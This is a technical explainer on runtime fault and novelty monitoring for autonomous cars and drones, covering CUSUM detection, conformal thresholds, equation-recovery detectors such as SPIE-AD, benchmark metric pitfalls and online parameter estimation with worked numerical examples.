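An error raises the total S if it is more probable after the change than before, and lowers S otherwise. S never falls below zero, so a long period of good predictions can't hide a later problem. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b.

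Suppose a car's forecasts of other vehicles' positions are normally off by 4 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the average rises to 5 metres in an unfamiliar scene. If both distributions are bell curves, the logarithm simplifies to ε − 4.5. Five successive errors of 5.1, 4.9, 5.6, 5.2 and 5.4 metres then bring the total to 0.6, 1.0, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.7. With a threshold of 3, the fifth error triggers the alarm. None of the five is unusual alone, since normal traffic would produce an error above 5.6 metres about once in 18 steps.

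A higher threshold delays detection but makes false alarms rarer. After the change, the total in this example grows by an average of 0.5 per step, so it takes about six steps to reach a threshold of 3 and about twelve to reach a threshold of 6. The average time before a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least e^b steps for a threshold of b, which is 20 steps for the lower threshold and 403 for the higher one. Doubling the delay therefore raises this guaranteed minimum about twentyfold, which is worthwhile if the car can wait six more steps.

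*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) applies CUSUM to two models that forecast the paths of surrounding vehicles. The models' errors cluster around two levels, a low one in steady traffic and a high one in complicated traffic, so a threshold suited to the motorway would cause constant alarms in a city centre. Guo and Su's version of CUSUM estimates at each step which level applies and adjusts the threshold to match. It takes about 5 milliseconds per step, compared with 39 for an ensemble.

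Classic CUSUM requires the distribution g, which nobody has for an unknown unknown. Guo and Su therefore compared three degrees of knowledge about g. When nothing is known about g, the monitor assumes that the errors will shift upwards by a fixed amount. They also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

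| Knowledge of the change | Delay in steps | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 8.2 | 0.034 | 0.95 |
| Mean and variance only | 9.1 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| None | 12.4 | 0.035 | 0.895 |

Not knowing the change thus delays detection by about four steps. It hardly affects false alarms, because their rate depends mainly on normal errors, which developers can measure in advance. The delay in seconds depends on the sampling rate. At ten steps per second, a delay of 12.4 steps is 1.2 seconds. At two per second it is 6.2 seconds, longer than the time between the first detection of Herzberg and the crash in Tempe. A forecast of where a vehicle will be in three seconds also cannot be fully checked until those three seconds have passed.

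The false-alarm rate of 0.035 may be higher than it looks. Guo and Su define the rate as one divided by the average number of steps before a false alarm, so by that definition 0.035 means a false alarm about every 29 steps. In a separate simulation with changing traffic, their detector averaged about 2,200 steps between false alarms, with a delay of 11.2 steps. At ten steps per second, 2,200 steps is still less than four minutes.

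The unfamiliar cases in this study were also artificial. The researchers altered recorded vehicle paths from a chosen moment onwards, using physically possible changes that an algorithm had selected to mislead the forecasting model. They could therefore measure the delay from an exact starting time. But a flooded road or fresh concrete may not change how other vehicles move, so a monitor that tracks forecasting errors could miss it completely.

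A follow-up paper, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), examines pairs of successive errors. This lets the monitor detect a change in how often errors jump between low and high levels, even if the levels themselves stay the same. The monitor's AUROC was 0.93 on motorway data, 0.89 on mixed urban data and 0.84 on dense, unstructured city traffic. In the same comparison, CUSUM with two error levels scored between 0.77 and 0.88, well below the previous year's results, so these scores depend heavily on the test.

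### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous scenes

A car needs to detect whether its plan is about to fail, and novelty is only indirect evidence of that. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe". Their example is a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, a neural network's output may become highly uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the robot's task and the robot should carry on as normal.

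*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured how well novelty predicts failure in VAD, an end-to-end driving planner. A plan counted as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. By this standard, VAD failed in 31% of 5,119 recorded frames. The novelty of the camera features predicted these failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.500), and the novelty of VAD's internal bird's-eye view of the scene was only slightly better (0.526).

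Monitors trained on examples of failure did much better. One that used VAD's internal planning data reached 0.844, and another that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.900. Adding the internal data to the second monitor brought no measurable benefit, which is useful for anyone who has to monitor a planner without access to its internals.

Novelty detection may still be useful despite these results. The frames came from the same collection of city drives as the training data, so most of VAD's failures probably occurred in familiar kinds of scene, where a novelty score has little to detect. In a similar test by Advani and colleagues on a model that draws lane maps, novelty did predict errors, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. The trained monitors, by contrast, detect the kinds of failure in their training examples but are not guaranteed to detect new kinds.

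The definition of failure also makes the trained monitors look better than they are. A plan can stray 2 metres from the human's path, and so count as a failure, simply because the car drives a little faster or slower. For plans that came within a metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian, which matter more for safety, the monitors' AUROC was only about 0.70. All of these tests used recordings, so the planner's choices had no effect on what happened next.

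A scene can look familiar and still be dangerous. Each half of the articulated bus looked like an ordinary vehicle, and most of the model failures that Bogdoll's method found were in seemingly normal situations. A reversed steering connection can leave every camera image, and each signal on its own, looking normal. Some monitors therefore check for contradictions within the system rather than for novelty. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), for example, is for driving models that describe an intended manoeuvre in words before producing a path, and it checks whether the path matches the description. It could detect the error if a model describes a stop and then plans a path that continues, but not if the description and the path rest on the same mistake.

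### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the hazard it looks for is rare. Let p be the proportion of scenes that are hazardous, D the proportion of those that the detector catches, and F the proportion of harmless scenes that trigger it anyway. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(hazard | alarm) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The 2026 follow-up by Guo and Su provides realistic values for D and F. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar cases, their detector also flagged 24% of the normal cases on the motorway data, and 39% in dense city traffic. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is hazardous and that the better of these rates applies to each scene. A fleet that passes through a million scenes then meets 100 hazards:

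| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 239,976 | 759,924 | 999,900 |

About one alarm in 2,500 is genuine. Cutting the false-positive rate from 24% to 0.1% without losing any detections would raise that to about one in 11. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless scene in 10,500.

The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the hazard is. Guo and Su (2025) also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are genuine across all thresholds. This area was only 0.11 and 0.20 for the two forecasting models, whose AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.95.

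A better novelty detector would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose 1% of the million scenes contain something new and a perfect detector flags exactly those. It would raise 10,000 alarms, at most 100 of them for hazards, and would miss every hazard that looked familiar.

A second monitor can filter the alarms of the first. If it also catches 95% of hazards, wrongly confirms only 1% of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 90 genuine alarms and 2,400 false ones remain. That is a large improvement, but still only one alarm in 28 is genuine. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two monitors trained on the same drives are likely to flag the same harmless scenes.

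How many false alarms a car can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. A car could ease off the accelerator for a second fairly often with little disruption, but it could not brake hard or call for human help in a quarter of all scenes. A weak alarm is therefore most useful if it triggers a mild precaution first, while the monitor gathers more evidence.

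## Detecting changed dynamics when the data look normal

To detect a hidden dynamics change such as a reversed steering connection, a monitor has to examine how the readings relate to each other.

### Same readings, different dynamics

A hovering drone provides a simple example. Let x be its height above or below the target, in units that give x a standard deviation of 1. Each reading depends on the previous one and on a random disturbance:

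x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

In normal flight, a is 0.9, so the drone drifts back to its target slowly, and the noise has a variance of 0.19. Then a falls to 0.5 and the noise variance rises to 0.75, so the drone returns faster but gusts push it about more. Once the readings settle, their variance is

Var(x) = Var(noise) / (1 − a²)

This gives 0.19/0.19 = 1 before the change and 0.75/0.75 = 1 after it. The mean is 0 both times. If the noise follows a bell curve, single readings have the same bell-curve distribution before and after the change, so no check on their size or spread will find a difference.

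The correlation between successive readings equals a, so it drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The jumps between readings also become larger, with about 2.5% bigger than 1 before the change and about 32% afterwards.

A monitor can detect this by estimating a from a window of n readings:

â = Σ x(t)·x(t+1) / Σ x(t)²

The typical error of an estimate from n readings is about √((1 − a²)/n). With 100 readings, the estimate would be 0.9 ± 0.04 before the change and 0.5 ± 0.09 after it, which are easy to tell apart. With 20 readings, the errors grow to about 0.10 and 0.19, and some windows from the changed system will look normal. At ten readings per second, a 100-reading window takes ten seconds to fill, and a window with half its readings from before the change and half from after gives an estimate near 0.7.

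Comparing each reading with the old model's prediction would detect the change sooner here. The standard deviation of the prediction error more than doubles, from 0.44 to 0.95, starting with the first step after the change. Estimating *a* takes longer but also gives its new value, which a controller could use to adapt.

The example depends on the noise variance rising by just enough to offset the change in dynamics. If it had stayed at 0.19, the variance of the readings would have fallen to 0.25, and a simple check on their spread would have caught the change. Few real faults will cancel out so exactly, but feedback can hide a fault in a similar way. An autopilot that compensates for a weak motor keeps the drone at its usual height, even though each command now produces less thrust.

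### Recovering equations from a window of data

Banerjee and Gupta's *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* extends this idea to systems with several variables. Their detector, SPIE-AD (sparse model identification–enhanced anomaly detection), monitors the coefficients of the equations that produce the signals. A machine-written summary on PaperNotes gives the steps and formulas, but it may contain errors and is less reliable than the paper.

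SPIE-AD cuts the signals into windows and fits equations of the following form to each one:

dX/dt = f(X, ω, t)

X stands for the measured variables and ω for the coefficients. To find which terms belong in f, the software starts with all products of the variables up to some order M. With n variables, there are (M+n)!/(M!·n!) such terms for each equation. Two variables and M = 2 give six candidates: 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. Three variables and M = 3 give 20. A sparse model keeps only a few of these terms and sets the other coefficients to zero.

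An existing regression method, SINDY-MPC, makes the first fit. On noisy recordings, its coefficients jump from one window to the next even when nothing has happened to the system, which would cause many false alarms. SPIE-AD therefore refines them with a liquid time-constant network, a neural network whose units follow differential equations of their own. *FLUID* (2026) gives the equation for the state h of such a unit, here with s for the output of a small network that receives h and the input:

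dh/dt = −h/τ + s·(A − h)

τ is a fixed time constant and A a learned parameter. A larger s makes the unit respond faster, so the network can adjust its speed to the signal.

The refinement has limited freedom. It may not bring back a term that the first fit removed, and each remaining coefficient has to stay within a fraction ψ of its first value. If the first fit gives 2 and ψ is 0.1, the refined value lies between 1.8 and 2.2. A numerical solver then runs the refined equations to produce a reconstructed signal Y, and training reduces its squared distance from the measured signal:

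Σ ‖Y(t) − X(t)‖²

All this works only if the data determine the coefficients. *Enabling Physical AI at the Edge* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) states that its recovery method requires different sets of coefficients to produce different measurements, and assumes that they do. On the road, this assumption may fail for long periods. A car driving straight provides no data on how it responds to steering, so its recovered equations can't reveal a reversed connection, or ice, until it turns.

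### A normal range without examples of faults

SPIE-AD next reduces the coefficients of a window to one number, ρ, by comparing them with the coefficients ω₁ to ω_N from N normal windows:

ρ(ω) = (1/N) · Σ ωᵢᵀω

Each term is the sum of the products of matching coefficients. The drone has only one coefficient, so ρ is about 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 in normal flight and 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 after the change.

Developers now need to decide how far ρ may stray from its normal average σ, and they have no examples of the fault to help them. SPIE-AD uses conformal inference, a way of setting such limits without assuming any particular distribution. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, describe the version that splits the data in two. One half serves to fit the model. On each of the m examples in the other half, the calibration set, the developer measures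 the distance from the expected value, here |ρ − σ|. The limit d is the k-th smallest of these distances, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A new normal example then falls between σ − d and σ + d with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new example is like the calibration examples, its distance is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(m + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration windows and α = 0.05, d is the 95th smallest distance. For the drone with windows of 100 readings, the normal range would run from about 0.73 to 0.89, and the changed system's 0.45 is far outside it.

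The guarantee requires the new window and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Windows from a single flight break this condition because the battery drains and the wind picks up, so a range calibrated in calm weather has no guarantee in a storm. Lei and colleagues also stress that the guarantee is an average, so a range can cover 95% of all normal windows but far fewer of those in strong wind. SPIE-AD adds the condition that the recovered equations reproduce the signal to within a chosen error.

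The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults. A false alarm rate of 5% on ten-second windows still allows 18 false alarms an hour.

Because ρ is a sum of products, it can also miss some faults. Suppose a system has two coefficients, normally 2 and 1, so that ρ is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. A fault that changes them to 1 and 3 gives 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 again, and the monitor raises no alarm. Large coefficients can also dominate the sum and hide changes in small ones, unless the developer rescales them first.

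### The insulin pump and two vehicle tests

The method developed from work on the insulin cartridge fault. In *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Cyber-Physical Systems using Statistical Conformance*, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023) simulated a patient and fitted seven coefficients that govern glucose and insulin. Their index was the largest relative deviation of any coefficient from its normal value, minus 0.01. Using the largest deviation avoids the cancellation that can affect ρ.

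The simulated blockages ranged from 20% to 80% and lasted 50 to 150 minutes. The index rose far above its normal range in all ten runs. Five runs had only a blockage, and glucose stayed within its safety limit. In the other five, the patient also entered a false meal, and that combination could push glucose past the limit.

The alarm was clear, but the coefficients did not clearly identify the fault. A blocked cartridge does not change the volume through which glucose from a meal spreads, yet in the blockage runs the fitted coefficient for that volume ranged from 180 to 288, against a true setting of about 200. The fitting software evidently accounted for the missing insulin by adjusting whatever coefficients it could. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use recovered coefficients to correct a controller.

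The conformal calculation in this experiment is also wrong. Maity and colleagues wanted 95% coverage from six calibration runs, which would require the seventh smallest of six distances. No such distance exists, so no finite range can guarantee that coverage. They used the fourth smallest because they halved the number of runs a second time before applying the formula. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration runs. The mistake hardly matters for these faults, which lay far outside the range, but it would matter for subtler ones.

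Aircraft faults were subtler. In *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems*, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2024) simulated a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The normal range of the index ended at 0.11, and the faulty flights scored between 0.11 and 0.22. The coefficient check caught nine of ten faulty flights, while a check on the aircraft's pitch angle caught none. Such a fault may be harmless by itself, but Banerjee, Maity and colleagues point out in *Statistical Conformance Checking of Aviation Cyber-Physical Systems by Mining Physics Guided Models* that it can be fatal when combined with an automatic system, such as MCAS, that relies on the same sensor.

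The 2024 paper also includes a simulation of a car braking for a stationary car ahead. A programming error stores the number 10,000 in a variable too small to hold it, so the controller reads 16 instead and brakes too gently. The coefficient check caught this fault in all 11 runs. However, Maity and colleagues did not count false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alarm all the time would also have received a perfect score.

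### Results on the eight benchmarks

Banerjee and Gupta's 2026 tests are more demanding, because they use a score that penalises false alarms. Precision, P, is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall, R, is the share of faulty readings that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Of the eight benchmarks, two simulate drones, two simulate insulin delivery, and two simulate faults in the F-8, a jet aircraft whose equations of motion are a common test problem. The other two are recordings, one of blocked tubes in Medtronic insulin pumps and one of brain activity during epileptic seizures. The training data contain ordinary anomalies but none of the hidden changes, and the test data contain both.

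The machine-written summary gives F1 scores for six of them. The last column is derived from these scores, since a detector's precision and recall must each be at least F1/(2 − F1).

| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best rival | SPIE-AD's precision and recall are each at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, UAVEMA (simulated) | 96.5% | 36.0% | 93% |
| Drone, UAVSimG (simulated) | 94.2% | 64.3% | 89% |
| F-8 aircraft, F8Stuck (simulated) | 92.0% | 80.3% | 85% |
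| Insulin cartridge (simulated) | 91.5% | 13.8% | 84% |
| Insulin tube (recorded) | 70.0% | 57.9% | 54% |
| Epilepsy (recorded) | 69.0% | 33.1% | 53% |

Banerjee and Gupta report that SPIE-AD also outperformed the competing methods on the second F-8 fault, the remaining insulin simulation, and six established collections of real-world anomalies.

SPIE-AD does well in simulation, but its scores fall to about 70% on recorded data, where it leads the best rival by 12 points for the insulin tube and 36 for epilepsy. A score of 70% could mean that it catches every fault but raises nearly one false alarm for each correct one, or that it raises no false alarms but misses almost half of the faults. The difference matters a great deal for a vehicle. According to the summary, Banerjee and Gupta acknowledge that SPIE-AD misses some genuine events.

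Refining the coefficients with the neural network helped little in the simulations, where noise was low, but helped a lot on the recordings. Road and flight data are noisy too, so the results on the recordings are probably the better guide to how much the refinement would help on a vehicle.

The benchmarks test less than their name implies. Like the insulin test, they show whether a detector notices a hidden dynamics change that was missing from its training. They don't show how it would cope with something its designers had not imagined, because neurologists have long studied seizures and engineers can easily imagine a jammed control surface.

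### How two common practices inflate scores

Many anomaly detectors have much higher published scores than the ones compared with SPIE-AD here. Banerjee and Gupta attribute much of the difference to two evaluation practices, and independent work supports their claim about the first.

Under point adjustment, a detector that flags a single reading during a fault receives credit for every reading in it, so even random flagging can score well. Suppose a test has 1,000 readings, of which 100 in a row are faulty, and a detector flags 5% of all readings at random. It will flag about 5 faulty readings and 45 normal ones, giving it a precision of 10%, a recall of 5% and an F1 score of 7%. It has over a 99% chance of flagging at least one faulty reading, and point adjustment then credits it with all 100. This raises its precision to 69%, its recall to 100% and its F1 score to 82%.

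Real evaluation software can also give random output a high score. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, measured an adjusted F1 score of 0.891 for random numbers on artificial data. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) cites work in which random guessing outperformed leading methods.

Point adjustment reflects the reasonable idea that an operator who receives one warning during a fault may not need a second. *Navigating the Metric Maze* points out that calculating precision before the adjustment would keep this idea without inflating the score. In the example, precision would stay at 10% and F1 would be 18%. A vehicle also needs the warning early, but point adjustment gives a detector the same credit for flagging the last reading of a fault as for flagging the first. At ten readings per second, the alarm in the example could come almost ten seconds late and still get full credit. One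 variant therefore counts a fault as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of steps. The machine-written summary reports that the high adjusted score of Anomaly Transformer, a leading neural network, on the second F-8 fault came from late detections.

The other practice is to try many alarm thresholds on the test data and report the best result. A detector scores each reading and raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold. Choosing the threshold this way uses knowledge of the faults that nobody has on the road before they happen. To show how much the two practices inflate a detector's results, Banerjee and Gupta built a deliberately crude one, AnomalySimpleton. It compares the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each test window with those of a training window, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set percentage. With point adjustment and settings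 tuned on the test data, untrained methods of this kind matched or beat the trained ones.

Better metrics don't fully protect against picking the best of several results. On a standard archive of 250 recordings, Lyu checked how often random scores came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. With affiliation-F1, a popular replacement metric, a single random attempt came that close on 11% of the recordings, the best of three on about a quarter, and the best of 41 on 98%. With AUROC, the usual measure for novelty detectors, it took the best of 11 attempts to come that close on a quarter of the recordings. Random scores came that close much less often with unadjusted F1, which Banerjee and Gupta use, but *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that small changes in a detector's scores can shift this metric considerably.

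According to the summary, the precision and recall of nearly all the rival detectors fell close to zero when there were no labelled faults for choosing a threshold. That result may understate how well they can perform, because conformal inference works with any score, and a developer could use it to set a rival's threshold from normal data alone, as SPIE-AD does. The fairest comparison would give every detector the same kind of threshold, so any remaining difference would come from what each one measures.

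### Whether such changes are out-of-distribution

Banerjee and Gupta argue that unknown unknowns are not out-of-distribution. According to the summary, their evidence includes Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare the distributions of single variables. The tests showed no significant difference between normal data and data with the hidden changes in the eight benchmarks, but clear differences in standard anomaly collections. This result fits their claim, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the distributions are equal.

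As with the reversed steering, the claim holds for single readings but not for their joint distribution. In a plot of each of the drone's readings against the next, a narrow diagonal band turns into a much rounder cloud.

SPIE-AD calculates its coefficients only from a window of data. If a fault left the distribution of windows unchanged, the distribution of coefficients would also stay the same, and SPIE-AD could not detect the fault. Any fault it does detect must therefore have changed the distribution of windows. Such faults are out-of-distribution in the joint sense, and SPIE-AD is a good way to measure the difference.

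Methods without equations can therefore also detect hidden dynamics changes, provided they examine several readings together. In the benchmark, Anomaly Transformer scored 80.3% on the F-8 fault in the table, without point adjustment and without recovering any equations. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combined 44 rules, which software had extracted from flight logs, with five models trained without fault labels. The combination detected 94% of anomalies across six types of simulated drone fault, with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. These figures can't be compared with SPIE-AD's because some of the faults, which included heavy wind and sensor failures, may well have produced unusual single readings.

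Recovering equations still has the practical advantage of needing less normal data. A window of 100 readings from each of six sensors contains 600 numbers, and a general-purpose network needs a lot of normal data to learn which combinations are usual. Sparse equations reduce the window to a few coefficients, and a developer can estimate their normal ranges from far fewer examples.

Taken literally, the paper's definitions also leave a gap. According to the summary, an unknown unknown changes the coefficients but not the distribution of readings, while an ordinary anomaly changes the distribution but not the coefficients. When a car hits ice and slides sideways, both change, so the event fits neither definition. A vehicle needs to detect this case at least as much as the others, and a check on single readings may well give the first warning of it.

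### From simple equations to a complete vehicle

SPIE-AD needs a short set of equations that describes the system well, which physics supplies for the motion of a drone or an aircraft. Recovering the coefficients of those equations is still inexact. Xu and colleagues compared three recovery methods on simulated F-8 flights, and the mean squared error of the reconstructed signal ranged from 4.2 to 6.9, with standard deviations of about half those values or more. Less precise recovery requires a wider normal range, so a fault must be larger to be detected. Computing the coefficients also adds to the time needed to fill the window.

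No short equation describes how camera images change in city traffic or how a pedestrian decides to cross. A monitor like SPIE-AD could therefore cover the car's own motion but not the scene around it.

None of the eight benchmarks involves a car. The closest test is the 2024 braking simulation, which models the car with three linear equations as it approaches one stationary vehicle on a clear road. A complete driving system also involves hills, traffic, changing tyre grip and a planner whose driving style may depend on the situation.

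Ordinary use also changes a vehicle's dynamics. A delivery drone becomes lighter when it drops its parcel, and a car responds differently with five passengers than with one. If the calibration data leave out these changes, the monitor will raise an alarm at each delivery. If the data include them, the normal range widens, and the monitor may miss a motor that has lost as much thrust as a parcel weighs. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the monitor the known load and calibrating a separate range for each load, but this works only for changes they have thought of.

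## Relearning how the vehicle moves during a trip

When a delivery drone drops its parcel or damages a propeller, the same commands produce different motion. An alarm can signal the change, but the planner also needs new values for its dynamics model. The software has to estimate them from a few seconds of data while the drone is still flying using the old values.

### Recursive least squares

The standard method is recursive least squares, which revises an estimate after each reading and doesn't need to store earlier readings. Suppose a drone's vertical acceleration y depends on its extra thrust command u:

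y = θ·u + noise

The unknown coefficient θ is the acceleration per unit of command. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) describes the version with exponential forgetting, which chooses the θ that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

Σ λ^(k−i) · (y(i) − θ·u(i))²

Here k is the latest reading, and the forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.8, the latest reading has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, and a reading from ten steps ago 0.11. The sum also includes a term for the starting estimate, whose weight shrinks at the same rate.

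Each new reading requires two short calculations:

R(new) = λ·R + u²

θ(new) = θ + (u / R(new)) · (y − θ·u)

R measures how much recent information supports the estimate. The larger it is, the less a single prediction error changes θ.

Suppose θ is normally 2.0 m/s² per unit and damaged propellers cut it to 1.2. The software starts with the old value of θ and R = 5. The readings in this example have no noise, to keep the arithmetic simple.

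| Command u | Measured y | Predicted θ·u | R(new) | New estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.68 | 8.0 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 1.52 |
| −2 | −2.4 | −3.04 | 9.1 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.38 | 8.3 | 1.36 |

The planner can use the new value in its next cycle. To accelerate upward at 1 m/s², it would have commanded 0.5 units before the damage and now commands 0.74. The correct command is 0.83, so the drone still accelerates too slowly, but by much less than it would with the old value.

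A lower forgetting factor, λ, makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier. If every command is 1 or −1, removing 90% of the initial error takes about 10 readings with λ = 0.8 and about 230 with λ = 0.99. At ten readings per second, those take about 1 second and 23 seconds. If the noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the settled estimate fluctuates by about 0.17 with λ = 0.8 and by only 0.035 with λ = 0.99.

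When several coefficients are unknown, R becomes a matrix. A drone can then jointly estimate its response to thrust and a steady push from the wind, and a car can jointly estimate its steering response and the effect of a crosswind.

### Why the data must be informative

In the table's third row, the command is zero. The reading contains no information about θ, so the estimate stays the same, but R still falls because the software keeps forgetting old readings. If the drone then hovers for another 20 steps without any extra command, R falls from 8.3 to about 0.1. If it next issues a tiny command of 0.1 and a gust causes a prediction error of 0.3 m/s², the estimate jumps from 1.36 to about 1.7. Without the long hover, the same gust would have moved the estimate by less than 0.005.

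This is known as covariance windup. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) notes that exponential forgetting behaves well under persistent excitation, meaning that the data keep supplying information about every coefficient. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) defines the condition exactly. For a single command, it requires fixed positive numbers α and β and a window length such that, in every window,

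α ≤ Σ u² ≤ β

When a model has several coefficients, the commands must also vary in ways that separate their effects. Suppose a car normally turns at 2 degrees per second for each degree of steering. With the steering held at 2 degrees, it turns at 3 degrees per second instead of 4. The steering may have lost a quarter of its effect, or a crosswind may be reducing the turn rate by 1 degree per second. More readings at 2 degrees can't distinguish these explanations, but a single reading at 4 degrees can, because the first predicts a turn of 6 degrees per second and the second predicts 7.

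Tyre grip is the hardest case for a car. A common textbook formula, the brush model, gives the braking force F of a tyre as

F = μN · [1 − (1 − z)³], with z = C·s / (3μN)

N is the load on the tyre, C its stiffness, s its slip (how far its rotation lags behind the car's speed) and μ the grip coefficient, about 0.9 on dry asphalt and 0.3 on snow. The formula holds until z reaches 1, when the whole tyre slides. With very little slip, the formula gives a deceleration of 0.48 m/s² on asphalt and 0.46 on snow, a difference about as large as the effect of a 0.2% slope. With twelve times as much slip, the car slows at 4.7 m/s² on asphalt and 2.8 on snow, and the difference is easy to measure.

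A car driving straight at a steady speed puts so little force on its tyres that it learns almost nothing about their grip. Hard braking or a sharp turn would reveal the grip, but on snow it could also cause a skid. A brake test on an empty stretch of road is safer, but its result may be wrong for the next patch of ice.

Directional forgetting methods avoid windup by discarding old information about a coefficient only when new readings provide information about it. This keeps a long straight drive from spoiling the steering estimate, but the old estimate will be wrong if the steering has changed since.

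### Testing for faults that normal operation hides

Ordinary data sometimes contain no trace of a fault. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies machines in which an actuator has weakened but the current task doesn't use it. The recorded motion then has exactly the same distribution as before the fault, so even a perfect monitor for changed dynamics would find nothing. The fault matters only when a later task needs that actuator.

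The method sends short test pulses to the actuators before the next task is known. It compares each response with the one a model predicts for a fault in that actuator, then updates the probability of a fault. For example, if the probability that a control surface has weakened is 10%, and the measured response is four times as likely with the fault as without it, the probability rises to 31%. A few more pulses help estimate how much of the actuator's effect remains.

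Let G be that remaining fraction. The controller multiplies its commands by

c = E[G] / E[G²]

where E stands for the average over the possible values. If G is certainly 0.5, the controller doubles its commands. If G is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, c is 1.92, because the formula corrects a little less when the remaining effect is uncertain.

The system then decides whether it is ready for each possible task. It predicts the average performance m and its standard deviation σ, and calculates a lower limit

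L = m − σ·√((1 − α)/α)

where α is the accepted risk of falling below L. With α = 0.1, the limit is three standard deviations below the average. If m is 0.90 and σ is 0.05, L is 0.75. A task that requires 0.80 therefore goes to a fallback, even though the predicted average is well above the requirement.

With two extra test runs on simulated robots, the method detected 76% of faults, compared with 60% for the best of seven rival methods. Its average error in estimating the remaining effect was 0.15, compared with 0.23. The advantage was large for severe faults and disappeared for mild ones, whose effects were hard to distinguish from noise.

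The certificates are less convincing, since 15% of them failed in the comparison above. In another simulation, a walking robot and a racing car had faults of severities missing from the calibration data. The system declined 64% of the time, and 27% of its certificates still failed. The lower limit is valid only if the model of possible faults is well calibrated, and the method assumes that at most one actuator has changed. Each test pulse would also be risky on a real road, because a car can't safely jerk its steering in traffic to test it.

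### Learning the form of a disturbance in advance

A single coefficient can't fully describe how wind affects a drone, because the force depends on the drone's speed, its tilt and the airflow from its own rotors. Retraining a whole neural network mid-flight would be too slow, so some systems learn the general form of the disturbance in advance and adjust only a few parameters during the flight.

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, divide the unknown force into two parts:

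force ≈ φ(position, velocity) · a(wind)

A neural network computes the functions φ, which are the same in every wind, while the twelve coefficients a depend on the current wind. To train φ, the researchers flew a drone for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 22 km/h. In each training round, the software fitted a to one batch of readings from a single wind, then adjusted the network so that φ with the same coefficients also predicted a second batch.

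A drone tilts into the wind, so the network φ could learn to recognise the wind from the tilt instead of learning how forces arise. To prevent this, a second network learns to identify the wind from φ's output, and the training rewards φ for outputs from which the second network cannot do so.

In flight, the software updates only the coefficients:

da/dt = −κ·a − P·φᵀ·V⁻¹·(φ·a − y) + P·φᵀ·s

The term with φ·a − y reduces the error in the predicted force. Here y is the measured force and V is the noise level. The term with s, which combines errors in position and velocity, corrects departures from the desired path. P has the same role as 1/R in recursive least squares. The term −κ·a pulls the coefficients back towards zero, which keeps the controller stable even when the flight provides little information about some coefficients.

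O'Connell and colleagues tested the system in a wind tunnel with 1,296 separately controlled fans. A 2.6 kg drone flew six laps of a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide, taking 6.28 seconds per lap. The table gives the drone's average distance from its planned path in centimetres. INDI and L1 are two established controllers that estimate the disturbing force directly, without learned functions.

| Controller | No wind | 15 km/h | 31 km/h | 44 km/h | Varying, 22–39 km/h |
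|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned functions | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
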